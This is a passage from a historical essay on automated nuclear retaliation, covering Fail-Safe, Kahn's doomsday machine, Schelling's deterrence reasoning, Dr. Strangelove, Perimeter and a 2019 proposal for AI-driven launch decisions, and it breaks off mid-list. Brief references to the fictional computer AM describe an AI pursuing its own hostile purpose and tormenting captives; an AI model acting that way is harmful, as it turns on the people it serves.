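Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University, answered in a short pamphlet, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* (1963). In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Hook (1964) said he was attacking the novel's claim to "truth" about the "inescapability of accidental war". In an earlier exchange in the same magazine (Stern and Brustein, 1964), Kenneth Stern defended the pamphlet, writing that Hook wanted to correct the notion that a bomber might start a war for lack of a precaution that in fact existed. Robert Brustein, the magazine's critic, thought it absurd to refute such a trivial novel at all. Hook had the better argument, since the novelists had called their story true and it had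 sold 280,000 copies by the time *Time* attacked it.

Hook also complained that the novel made readers forget a greater danger to the free world. This is a separate argument, because a risk of accidental war could be real and still be worth taking.

The mathematics is partly on the novelists' side. If the chance of an accidental war is *p* each year and never changes, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

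1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance each year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 85 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 23% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 57% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% | 92% |

For any fixed *p* above zero, the result approaches certainty as *n* grows. But governments can change *p* by adding locks, improving procedures or giving up weapons. If the chance were 1 per cent in the first year and halved every year, the total would always stay below 2 per cent. The Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, written against a proposed freeze on nuclear weapons, accepts that no complex system is completely reliable, but objects to the step from "might fail" to "has to fail". The objection is sound, but the danger may still be large.

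A reviewer for the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, in *How Safe is Fail-Safe?* (1963), thought Burdick and Wheeler had contrived the plot of their novel, because so many attempts to stop the bombers had to fail. Suppose five safeguards each fail once in 100 times. If the failures are unrelated, all five fail together once in 10 billion times. But if three of them always fail together because of one event, such as jamming, the figure becomes one in a million. The reviewer was right that a run of separate failures is improbable, but some of the failures in the novel share a cause.

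The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, had already praised *Red Alert* as more thoughtful than any nonfiction on how a war might start, but he insisted that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." In his view, an accident leads to war when leaders fear they will lose their weapons if they wait. He acknowledged that keeping bombers in the air might cause more accidents, but thought it could still make war less likely, because leaders who know that some of their bombers will survive can wait for better evidence. The plot of *Fail-Safe* supports him, since the malfunction destroys Moscow, but the two leaders' decisions prevent a general war.

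None of this gives the yearly risk of nuclear war. Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, counts 66 years of nuclear deterrence without a nuclear war, starting in 1955. That record fits very different yearly risks. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 66 years without a nuclear war is 94 per cent. At 1 per cent a year the chance is 52 per cent, and at 3 per cent it is 13 per cent.

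Hellman, a Stanford professor, looks at near misses. Burst tyres had repeatedly punctured fuel tanks on Concorde airliners before one crashed in 2000, so engineers could have seen the danger earlier. He treats nuclear crises the same way and estimates the risk at about 1 per cent a year. In another paper, he gives a range of roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent.

These estimates rest heavily on judgement. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman considers 25 per cent a reasonable figure for the chance that they would have used it, since one of the two officers wanted to. Different guesses give very different results. If a crisis like Cuba comes every 50 years and has a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war, the yearly risk is about 0.7 per cent, but it falls to 0.05 per cent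 if such a crisis comes once a century and the chance is one in 20. Hellman is also estimating the risk of nuclear war from every cause, and most of his examples involve leaders and officers making decisions in a crisis, so his 1 per cent is not an estimate of the chance that a blown condenser will send bombers to Moscow.

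## The doomsday machine and the case for irrevocable retaliation

Under positive control, an enemy who blocked the orders could also prevent retaliation. Fail-deadly systems are meant to remove the temptation to do so. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the RAND strategist Herman Kahn described the most extreme fail-deadly system, which he called the *doomsday machine*, in order to argue against it.

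### Kahn's device

Kahn asked his readers to assume that 10 billion dollars would buy a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its owners would protect it, perhaps by burying it thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer with reliable lines to hundreds of sensors across the United States. The computer would trigger the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) reprints the passage.

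The sensors would detect the explosions, and the computer would only have to count to five. People would have made the decision long before, when they chose that number, and the machine would carry it out. Kahn included no check on who had exploded the bombs. Five Chinese bombs, or five American ones that went off by accident, would also trigger the machine and kill everyone, including the Russians.

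This version was meant to deter a direct attack on the United States. Kahn then imagined a variant for lesser offences, the *Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine*. Its computer would receive extensive information about world affairs, and the United States would publish a criminal code listing everything the Soviet Union must not do. If the computer detected any violation, it would blow up the world.

Kahn's third device, the *Homicide Pact Machine*, would ensure only that the two sides destroyed each other. Some people favoured a similar policy, in which neither country tries to limit the damage to itself. In *Herman Kahn*, a collection of highlights from Kahn's books, Wohlstetter (2010) says that this device, too, would destroy the world. Kahn's text contradicts that, since he thought neutral countries should prefer the homicide pact to the doomsday machine.

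Ordinary nuclear arsenals may be closer to a doomsday machine than Kahn believed. Daniel Ellsberg, who also worked at RAND, writes that Kahn was sure in 1961 that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had built such a machine or ever would. Ellsberg argues that their ordinary arsenals come close to being one, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and starve most of the world. In 1982, a year before scientists published that theory, Edward Teller, known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, assured Ellsberg that such weapons could not kill more than a quarter of the Earth's population.

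### Six properties of a deterrent, and the one it lacks

On page 146 of his book, Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, "non-accident prone" and controllable. The doomsday machine does well on the first five. It threatens everyone, nobody can stop it, and a Soviet leader would not need an expert to explain what it would do to Moscow. It would also be cheap. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, put American defence spending at 50 billion dollars a year, five times the price of Kahn's device.

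The machine's good mark for avoiding accidents is the most doubtful. Kahn thought it would minimise them, and his choice of trigger helps, because the computer counts explosions rather than approaching missiles. Neither the moon over Greenland nor the simulated attack on NORAD's screens would have set it off. But every sensor would report to the same computer. The faulty chip of June 1980 turned zeros into twos in a count of missiles, and a similar fault in a count of explosions could have ended the world. Kahn called coding errors important but mentioned them only in a parenthesis.

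He rejected the machine because nobody could control it. If deterrence failed, it would kill too many people and kill them "too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. Giving leaders a switch would not have satisfied him either. He doubted that any government would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world.

Kahn also expected the machine to provoke the other side. The Soviet Union would rush to build its own, and the two criminal codes would conflict at once, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the enemy to have a doomsday machine. He wrote that some people would find building the machine more provocative than an attack. The machine would also kill people who did not feel the quarrel was theirs, whom Kahn estimated at perhaps two-thirds of the world's inhabitants.

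Nearly everyone Kahn asked about the doomsday machine agreed with him. He had been wary of discussing it in case some colonel issued a formal requirement for one, but senior officers disliked the idea and senior civilians disliked it more. The exceptions, according to a passage collected in Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*, were some scientists and engineers who cared only about making deterrence as effective as possible. Kahn found their interest disquieting. He also asked people to choose between a force that no attack could destroy but that carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war, and one that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most chose the vulnerable force, according to Wohlstetter.

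Kahn used the doomsday machine mainly to criticize the belief that any nuclear war must be total and automatic. He wanted people who held that belief but found the machine repulsive to see how close their own policy came to it. He remarked that policy-makers at least preferred being killed by the other side to being killed by their own equipment.

### The argument for a threat nobody can withdraw

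The reasoning that leads to the machine is stronger than its reception suggests:

1. A threat deters only if the enemy believes it.
2. Leaders who have threatened to retaliate may flinch when the time comes, and the enemy knows this.
3. A machine cannot flinch.
4. Therefore, leaders who give retaliation to a machine make their threat believable, and deter attacks better than leaders who keep the decision for themselves.

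Schelling illustrated the importance of belief with a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who walks past the London police with explosives in his coat and his hand on the detonator. The police leave him alone because they are convinced he would set them off. The chemist says the explosives alone would not protect him.

But belief comes in degrees, and a small one may be enough. Schelling (1980) worked this out in *The Strategy of Conflict*, which first appeared in 1960. Suppose an attacker gains 1 unit if nobody retaliates, loses *X* units if somebody does, and gets nothing by staying at home. If the chance of retaliation is π, the attacker can expect

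(1 − π) − π*X*,

which is less than nothing once π is greater than 1/(1 + *X*). An attacker who stands to lose 99 times what he hopes to gain should therefore hold back at any chance above 1 per cent. A president who might well flinch could still be frightening enough.

The case for making retaliation certain is stronger in a crisis. If a potential attacker thinks the other side is about to strike, he expects to lose by waiting. If the value of waiting falls from zero to −50, the chance of retaliation needed to deter him rises from 1 per cent to 51 per cent. Kahn wrote that almost all experts on the Soviet Union agreed on only one circumstance in which it might attack, which was when its leaders thought they were forestalling an American attack.

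Leaders might flinch from retaliating. Kahn thought that a president whose anger had cooled would see that revenge could not undo the damage. Schelling expected the Soviet Union to assume that Americans would think it over and find a way to give it "one more chance". But he applied this mainly to threats made on behalf of other countries, and wrote that it hardly seemed necessary to tell the Russians that the United States would fight if they attacked it. The fear that leaders would flinch is therefore weakest for a direct attack on the United States, the case for which Kahn imagined his basic machine, and strongest for the minor offences in the criminal code, where blowing up the world would be most absurd.

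Governments also find it hard to promise restraint credibly. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy said that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba would bring "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". Schelling thought this clashed with Kennedy's own policy of measured responses, but argued that the Soviet leaders could not have been sure of moderation even if Kennedy had promised it.

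A machine cannot back down, but the enemy has to believe that its owners have given up control. Nikita Khrushchev simply claimed as much in 1959, when he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically". His colleagues repeated the last word in chorus. Schelling suspected that Khrushchev might not have had any such rockets at the time. A government that had built a real doomsday machine would have to prove that it had not kept a secret off switch. That could be dangerous, because plans showing that there was no switch could also show the enemy where to cut the wires. Schelling noted of threats in general that the evidence that convinces an enemy may also help him defeat the weapon.

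Schelling accepted the logic under certain conditions. If Americans could credibly arrange things so that they had to carry out the threat, he wrote, they "would not even be crazy to arrange it so", provided the Soviet leaders understood the consequences and had control over themselves. Those conditions are hard to meet, because the men who launch an attack may be rebels or may have misread a warning, and no threat to their government will stop an attack that the government did not order.

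### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling's alternative was a threat whose outcome neither side fully controls. He imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver floors the accelerator and tells the hitchhiker to throw the gun out the window. He does not have to convince anyone that he would choose to die, because the speed already endangers them both. The doomsday machine resembles a car that is perfectly safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to crash at 60. The trick would not work in that car, because the driver would never go that fast and the hitchhiker would know it.

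Schelling saw American troops in Europe in the same way. They could not stop a full Soviet invasion, but fighting them would create a risk of nuclear war that grew as the fighting spread. Even if a president expected to stay calm and the Soviet leaders believed him, both would know that alerts, accidents and frightened officers might carry them further than they meant to go. If the risk of all-out war is one in twenty and the enemy attacks anyway, there are still nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding all-out war.

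A threat that succeeds never has to be carried out, so making it too large does no harm unless it fails. But any threat can fail because a message goes astray or someone misjudges the enemy, so Schelling advised making the chance of punishment no higher than necessary. He added that the punishment may happen even when the enemy obeys, just as a watchdog that bites trespassers may also bite innocent visitors.

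The weakness of his alternative is that the danger has to be real. The false alarms and faulty circuits that Cold War engineers worked hard to eliminate help make such a threat frightening. In later work on the psychology of nuclear crises, Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott add that much of the chance comes from leaders' differing self-control and tolerance of risk, which no rival can fully predict. Relying on such chance to keep the peace is uncomfortable, but it leaves people able to stop. States that fear losing their leadership also have narrower remedies than Kahn's device, such as predelegation and the Soviet system Perimeter.

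### What the machine would cost even if it worked

The argument for the machine shows at most that it would prevent more attacks. Whether it would save lives is a separate question, and an invented example shows how the answer can differ. Assume that:

- without the machine, the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 per cent a year, and an attack and the response to it would kill 200 million people;
- with the machine, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent a year, but an attack would kill 3 billion people, about the population of the world in 1960;
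- the machine never misfires.

The *expected deaths* are the chance of an attack multiplied by the number of people it would kill, which gives an average per year.

| | Without the machine | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack each year | 1% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if an attack comes | 200 million | 3 billion |
| Expected deaths each year | 2 million | 3 million |

The machine prevents nine attacks out of ten but still raises expected deaths by half, because it makes an attack 15 times as deadly. It would have to prevent 14 attacks out of 15 to keep expected deaths from rising. Misfires averaging one every 10,000 years would add another 300,000 expected deaths a year. Even if the machine deterred every attack, it would have to misfire less than once in 1,500 years for expected deaths to be lower than with no machine.

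A supporter could reply that expected deaths are the wrong measure. Over 50 years, the chance of avoiding any attack is about 61 per cent without the machine and 95 per cent with it, and a person might reasonably care most about those odds. The reply has some merit, but those odds don't reflect how severe a war would be. A war that killed 200 million people would leave survivors to rebuild, while the machine, if triggered, would kill everyone. The table also leaves out the people who would otherwise have been born.

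Kahn's own figures were slightly more favorable to the machine. He supposed a more reliable deterrent might put ten times as many lives at risk, "one or two billion". If it also made attacks ten times rarer, the expected deaths would be the same. Kahn still thought the Western countries should refuse it, and he would sooner consider a weaker deterrent or even a dangerous degree of disarmament.

Schelling's idea of a reduced threat would lower expected deaths more than better engineering would. Suppose the device had only a one in ten chance of going off after an attack, an ordinary war killed 200 million people in the other nine cases, and the weaker threat still kept the yearly chance of attack at 0.1 per cent. Expected deaths would fall to 480,000 a year. Nobody knows whether a one in ten chance of extinction would deter as well as a certainty, but by Schelling's formula it should be ample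 to deter an attacker who is not already desperate.

### The machine in *Dr. Strangelove*

Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) shows what happens when the threat fails. General Jack D. Ripper, who commands an American bomber base, believes communists are poisoning Americans by fluoridating their water. He sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union under a plan that lets a lower commander order retaliation if the leaders in Washington are dead. The leaders are still alive, and the president invites the Soviet ambassador to the War Room to help stop the attack.

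The ambassador then reveals that his country has a doomsday machine. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a single American bomb on Soviet territory is enough to trigger it, whereas Kahn had suggested five. Computers would set off buried hydrogen bombs in jackets of "cobalt thorium G", an invented material, and a radioactive cloud would surround the Earth for 93 years. Any attempt to disarm the machine would also set it off. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, explains that this is essential, because an enemy who thought people could switch the machine off might gamble that they would. This is the commitment argument applied to a machine that its builders can no longer stop.

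The Soviet Union chose the machine partly because it cost a small fraction of a year's defence spending. In dialogue reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment (2002), the deciding reason was a report that the Americans were working on one too, and the fear of "a doomsday gap". The phrase is a parody of the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles that worried Americans in the late 1950s.

But the Soviet government has told nobody about the machine. Strangelove points out that the whole purpose is lost "if you keep it a secret". The ambassador replies that the premier loves surprises and was going to announce it at the Party Congress on Monday (quoted in Shmoop's *Dr. Strangelove Warfare Quotes*). Lindley (2009), in a guide to teaching with the film, considers this the clearest statement of the basic rule that a threat cannot frighten anyone who has not heard it. A secret doomsday machine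 has all the drawbacks of Kahn's device but does not deter an attack.

An announcement might even have stopped Ripper. He is deluded, but his plan depends on the president seeing that the bombers cannot be recalled and following them with a full attack to win the war. If he had known about the machine, he would have known that nobody could win. But he starts a nuclear war over fluoride, so he is hardly the calculating enemy that the argument for deterrence assumes.

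Ripper's aide works out the recall code, and all but one of the surviving bombers turn back. A Soviet missile has damaged the last bomber's radio, and its crew drop their bomb on a Soviet target, which sets off the doomsday machine. A human officer starts the catastrophe, and the film's computers, including the doomsday machine, work as their builders intended.

### What Kubrick took from Kahn and George

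Kubrick learned of *Red Alert*, the Peter George novel on which he based the film, from a 1960 review, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Stanley Kubrick’s doomsday machine and ‘Dr. Strangelove’*. The review was Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. Kubrick took the general who attacks without orders, the struggle to recall the bombers, and the Soviet doomsday device from the novel, where the device is buried under the Urals. Ellison also put his Russian computer in the Urals when he retold AM's history in 1995, but there is no evidence that he had George's novel in mind.

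The novel is serious, and Kubrick at first planned a serious film. Terry Southern, who worked on the script, recalled in an essay for The Criterion Collection that Kubrick woke up one morning and decided he could see nuclear war only as "some kind of hideous joke".

Kubrick took much of the joke from Kahn. According to Louis Menand's *New Yorker* essay on Kahn, Kubrick made his producer read *On Thermonuclear War*, met Kahn several times and took the term "doomsday machine" from the book. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher*, a review of a book about Kahn, says that Kubrick copied some lines word for word. After a special screening, Kahn jokingly asked whether that entitled him to a royalty, and Kubrick sternly told him that it didn't work that way.

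The same review traces the film's machine to Kahn alone, which cannot be right, since George's novel came out two years before Kahn's book. Menand writes that Kahn got the idea from *Red Alert* and supplied the name. Kubrick therefore probably got the device from George both directly and through Kahn, who had added the computer, the sensors and the argument about deterrence. The film kept Kahn's logic but left out his verdict against the machine, except for Strangelove's remark that a study he had commissioned found it impractical. Many viewers have since assumed that Kahn advocated it.

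### How AM differs

Kahn's computer and the one in the film carry out a decision that people made in advance, while AM makes its own decisions and is not meant to deter anyone. A deterrent threat includes a promise that nothing will happen if the enemy holds back, but in Gorrister's account AM makes no such promise. It does not tell anyone how to avoid being killed, and its five prisoners cannot earn their release by obeying. AM also keeps these five alive on purpose, whereas a doomsday machine is meant to kill everyone.

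The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine comes closest to AM, because its computer would have to follow events across the world and judge what they meant, much as AM had to follow a whole war. But that computer would only apply a code that Americans had written.

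## Automatic retaliation as actually built

As far as is publicly known, neither superpower built Kahn's doomsday machine. But both feared *decapitation*, a first strike that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. Missiles and submarines might survive such a strike but go unused, because under a fail-safe rule nobody fires without an order.

Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*, a review of a history of nuclear accidents, writes that secret American studies concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill American leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that missiles from submarines off the coast could arrive in six minutes. The United States responded mainly by letting more people order a launch. Soviet leaders disliked sharing that authority and relied more on machinery.

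### Authority given in advance

President Eisenhower first predelegated nuclear authority to air defence commanders. In late 1956 he allowed them to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). In late 1959 he approved wider instructions for the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

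Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes Eisenhower tightening the drafts because he worried that someone might assume the authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor.

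A commander's authority depended on the target. According to the National Security Archive, senior commanders could destroy incoming bombers, or submarines about to fire, without asking anyone. If Soviet troops attacked American forces abroad and the president was out of reach, commanders could use nuclear weapons against those troops but not against the Soviet Union. If the Soviet Union attacked the United States, the head of Strategic Air Command had to "make every effort" to consult the president. If he failed, he was to attack Soviet territory.

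President Kennedy left the instructions in force, although his aide McGeorge Bundy warned that a subordinate might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". In January 1963 Robert McNamara said he feared that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. He still recommended an updated version, which President Johnson approved in March 1964. When Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in that year's election, raised the subject, Johnson denied that commanders had this authority.

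The updated instructions, codenamed "Furtherance", were in force when *IF* published Ellison's story. Under them, an attack on the United States that killed the president would have brought a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked. Burr calls this response nearly automatic in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (2012). A general's note of March 1964 extended it to every country allied with Moscow or Beijing except Yugoslavia (National Security Archive, 2018). In October 1968 Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended allowing a limited response against the country that had attacked. His national security adviser, Walt Rostow, called the old policy "dangerous", and Johnson changed it the next day.

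It is unclear how much choice the commanders had before then. In notes of the 1968 meeting, published by the National Security Archive, the Secretary of Defense says that the old orders required a full response. The Archive's 2018 account says only that commanders could respond this way, and that they first had to confirm nuclear explosions on American soil. Burr, however, writes that even a conventional attack could have led to a nuclear response. The government still withholds much of the 1964 text, which might settle both points.

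The U.S. government also kept predelegation secret, so Soviet leaders could only guess that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. Dr. Strangelove points out the same flaw in the film's Soviet doomsday machine.

### A general in the air and orders by rocket

A commander with authority to retaliate also had to survive and reach the missile crews. Looking Glass, Strategic Air Command's flying command post, kept a general out of reach of a strike on headquarters. At first the general could only send orders to crews on the ground. On 17 April 1967, weeks after Ellison's story appeared, an airborne crew launched a Minuteman missile by radio for the first time, according to Boensch's *The Airborne Command Post System* (2024). Airborne crews could launch armed missiles this way only if the crews on the ground gave them access or had been killed.

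Blair, who served in the Looking Glass unit in the early 1970s, recalled that nobody there had much confidence in it. A nuclear explosion high over the United States would have sent out a pulse strong enough to damage electronics, and he thought the aircraft might have crashed.

Strategic Air Command also developed *command rockets*, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders from space. It asked for them in September 1961 and had three launch sites working in Nebraska by July 1963, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS)*. A permanent version, mounted on Minuteman missiles in Missouri, replaced them in October 1967 and stayed in service until 1991. Its rockets could broadcast for up to half an hour to bombers and missile crews within line of sight. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's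 *Emergency Rocket Communications System* lists six missiles at first and up to twelve by the mid-1980s, while Hill Air Force Base's *ERCS System* lists ten.

According to the museum, the rockets were for use if the command posts on the ground and in the air had been destroyed. But Blair thought the rockets depended heavily on the airborne command posts, because the missile crews first had to receive the order, probably from Looking Glass. The crews then read the order aloud into a device that recorded it for the rocket, and fired the rocket.

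In March 1967, the United States had predelegation, Looking Glass and the first command rockets. None of them would have started a war unless a person gave the order and crews carried it out.

### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders rejected predelegation because, Blair wrote, it clashed with a political culture in which all control came from the top. In the 1970s their engineers began work on Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which would send the launch orders if the leaders were dead.

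Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a newspaper article, described the system after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. American officials confirmed key details. The journalist David Hoffman later gave a similar account in his book *The Dead Hand*, which Warrior Maven quotes. Put together, the two accounts give this sequence:

1. Leaders who fear an attack activate the system. The General Staff, the highest military body, sends a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
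2. Duty officers go to a deep bunker shaped like a globe.
3. Sensors check for nuclear explosions, and other equipment checks whether the General Staff is still in contact.
4. If there have been explosions and all contact is lost, a launch order goes out through a buried antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles (970 kilometres) away.
5. The command rockets fly over the missile fields for about thirty minutes, transmitting the order. The nuclear missiles receive it and launch, without any action by their own crews.

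The Soviet Union tested most of this chain on 13 November 1984. Staff in a simulated war room in Leningrad activated the radio station, which sent the order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test range. The rocket took off and relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked two launches forty minutes apart and at first saw nothing unusual in them. Perimeter entered service in 1985, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*.

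Unlike Kahn's machine, Perimeter was switched off in normal times. Both responded to explosions, so a false warning alone would not have set Perimeter off. A large earthquake might have shaken the seismic sensors and cut the cables to Moscow at once, but Beudot says the system also measured light and air pressure. A single bomb exploding by accident in Moscow during a crisis would have been harder to distinguish from an attack, because it could have produced every sign the system looked for. RAND analysts treated a false indication from Dead Hand as one of three main ways an unintended nuclear war might start.

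### Whether the officers could refuse

Witnesses and historians disagree about the role of the officers in the bunker. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. In Hoffman's account, the officers *could* launch the command rockets once the conditions were met, which implies they could also decline.

One of Blair's sources was Valery Yarynich, a Soviet rocket forces officer who had worked on Perimeter. A column about him in West Hawaii Today (2012) calls the system "quasi-automatic". Two other insiders gave the American researcher John Hines contradictory accounts in interviews in the early 1990s. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said an automatic system was already in place. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that engineers had designed an automatic trigger but that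 the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

The evidence favours a system that included officers. Hoffman and Beudot both describe officers in the bunker, and even Blair's more automatic version needs a team. Surikov had no obvious reason to invent the rejection of a project he had worked on. RAND's description of a launch "without oversight" from national leaders fits either version, because the officers were not national leaders. But nobody has published the officers' orders, so the question remains open.

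The officers might not have made much difference. Petrov doubted his alarm partly because five missiles made no sense as an attack. Officers in a sealed bunker, with instruments indicating explosions and no reply from Moscow, would have had little reason to doubt an attack and nobody to ask.

### A reason to wait

Some of the people who knew Perimeter best thought it made war less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which Yarynich and another Russian, Zheleznyakov, said the Soviet Union built it to restrain its own leaders. Zheleznyakov said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads".

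The argument is that Perimeter makes waiting less risky for a leader. Suppose satellites report an attack that will land in fifteen minutes. Without Perimeter, a leader who waits may die before giving an order, so launching on warning looks safer. With Perimeter, he can activate the system and wait, because the missiles will launch even after his death if the attack is real, but will stay in their silos if the alarm is false and nothing explodes.

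This is a good argument for replacing launch on warning with Perimeter, but the Soviet Union adopted both. Blair thought each superpower was inclined to strike first in a crisis because it doubted all its ways of retaliating. The claim that Perimeter calmed anyone therefore rests mainly on insiders' accounts.

The argument would, however, make the secrecy less absurd, because Soviet leaders could feel reassured by a system that Americans had never heard of. But the system could not deter the Americans if they didn't know about it, and Yarynich, quoted in the 2012 column, called keeping Dead Hand secret "utter stupidity".

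Perimeter probably still exists. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and that a former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved. The former commander, Viktor Yesin, led the missile forces in the 1990s, and Warrior Maven points out that it is unclear what he meant by "improved". In 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control however modern it was, The Moscow Times (2020) reported, but that does not show how much of Perimeter is automatic today.

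### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 two American specialists in deterrence proposed that the United States might need an automatic system of its own. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued from shrinking decision time:

1. Deterrence requires an enemy to believe that the United States can detect an attack, decide on a response and order it in time.
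2. Missiles have already cut the warning from hours to minutes. New Russian and Chinese weapons, such as stealthy cruise missiles and very fast *hypersonic* missiles, might leave six minutes or less.
3. A president may not be able to do all of this in six minutes.
4. So the United States may need a system based on artificial intelligence that can.

The president would choose responses in advance. The system would detect an attack, pick the fitting response and order it. Lowther and McGiffin described this as "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch", because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming weapons. They also offered three alternatives: building forces that could better survive a first strike, striking first when intelligence showed an attack coming, or placing weapons near an enemy's borders to push it into negotiations. They admitted that AI often fails and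 would have no practice games of nuclear war to learn from. They wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time to respond, not any particular solution.

Luke O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied a few weeks later in *Whither Skynet?* that the threat was exaggerated. He argued that Russia's new hypersonic glider gives a president more time, because it is slower than an ordinary missile over a long distance. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, he thought, but an old one. The 1981 study estimating that leaders would have three and a half minutes supports his point that the danger is old, though it also shows that the problem Lowther and McGiffin described is real.

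O'Brien also doubted that a computer could judge an attack. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays Go, a board game in which every piece is visible, but in a crisis an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and then start destroying them. O'Brien preferred to protect the people who give the orders, for example with mobile command posts or a presidential aircraft that could refuel in the air. Submarines could also carry sealed letters telling their captains what to do if the government was gone, another form of predelegation.

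*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) reports further objections from Michael Horowitz, a political scientist. There have been no nuclear missile attacks to train a system on, so its makers would have to use simulated data. He also worried about *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook what it has not flagged. In one study, pilots said they would not trust an automatic engine-fire warning without other evidence, but in a simulator they did, and afterwards they remembered evidence that had never existed. Horowitz feared that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment", or that there would be no person in Petrov's role.

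Horowitz mainly argued that a country whose weapons can survive an attack does not have to hurry. Lowther and McGiffin had already noted that a second strike means accepting a first one. Horowitz's argument addresses the fear of losing the weapons better than the fear of losing the president, because surviving submarines still need orders. O'Brien's flying and mobile command posts address the second fear.

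The proposal's greatest weakness is that the American system could fire on a warning, whereas Perimeter waits for explosions. Even the very accurate hypothetical detector described earlier would produce its first false alarm after less than three years on average. Designers could make the system wait for more evidence, but then it would lose the time it was meant to save.

An article in War on the Rocks, which also published Lowther and McGiffin's proposal and O'Brien's reply, adds that a government could use automatic nuclear threats for aggression as well as defence. For instance, it might seize a neighbour's territory and announce that a machine would launch a nuclear strike if anyone tried to take it back.

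The idea of an American dead hand has survived but gained little support. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, reported on the growing use of AI in nuclear command. The reprint in Kritik Bakış says that an American dead hand is now under discussion, "if only by a minority". The supporter it quotes is Lowther, and the quotation comes from the 2019 article. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of how to modernise American nuclear command, wants AI to help people, not replace them, which is also the official American position.

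### Which steps the machines performed

| System | Detecting | Assessing | Deciding | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predelegation, from 1956 | Sensors and people | Commanders | Commanders, with authority from the president | Crews |
| Looking Glass, from 1961 | Sensors and people elsewhere | The general and staff | The president, or the general if authorised | Crews; from 1967, also radio signals from the air |
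| American command rockets, from 1963 | None | None | None: they carried an order someone had given | Rockets sent the order; crews obeyed it |
| Perimeter, from 1985 | Sensors | Mostly machines | Leaders activated it; officers probably made the final choice | Machines |
| Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, 2019 | Machines | Machines | The president in advance; a machine chose among the options | Machines |

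In 1967, no machine existed that would detect an attack and destroy the enemy without anyone's approval, though people feared one. The Soviet Union came closest in 1985 with Perimeter, which probably kept people at the start and near the end of the process. Perimeter also had far less freedom than AM, because it had one order to send and could not choose a target or a purpose.

In 1967 the most rigid part of the American system was a written instruction. If a Soviet attack had killed President Johnson that March, the surviving generals would have been under orders to destroy China too, whether or not China had done anything.

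## Malfunction, literal obedience and hostile will in stories of war computers

If the surviving generals had destroyed China in March 1967, no equipment would have failed and nobody would have disobeyed. A machine can also cause harm by doing what people told it to do, and several writers of the 1950s and 1960s built stories around this. Ellison instead gave AM a purpose of its own, an older idea that was less fashionable by then.

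### Four kinds of failure

A war machine can bring disaster in four ways:

- *malfunction*: a part breaks, and the machine does something its instructions did not call for;
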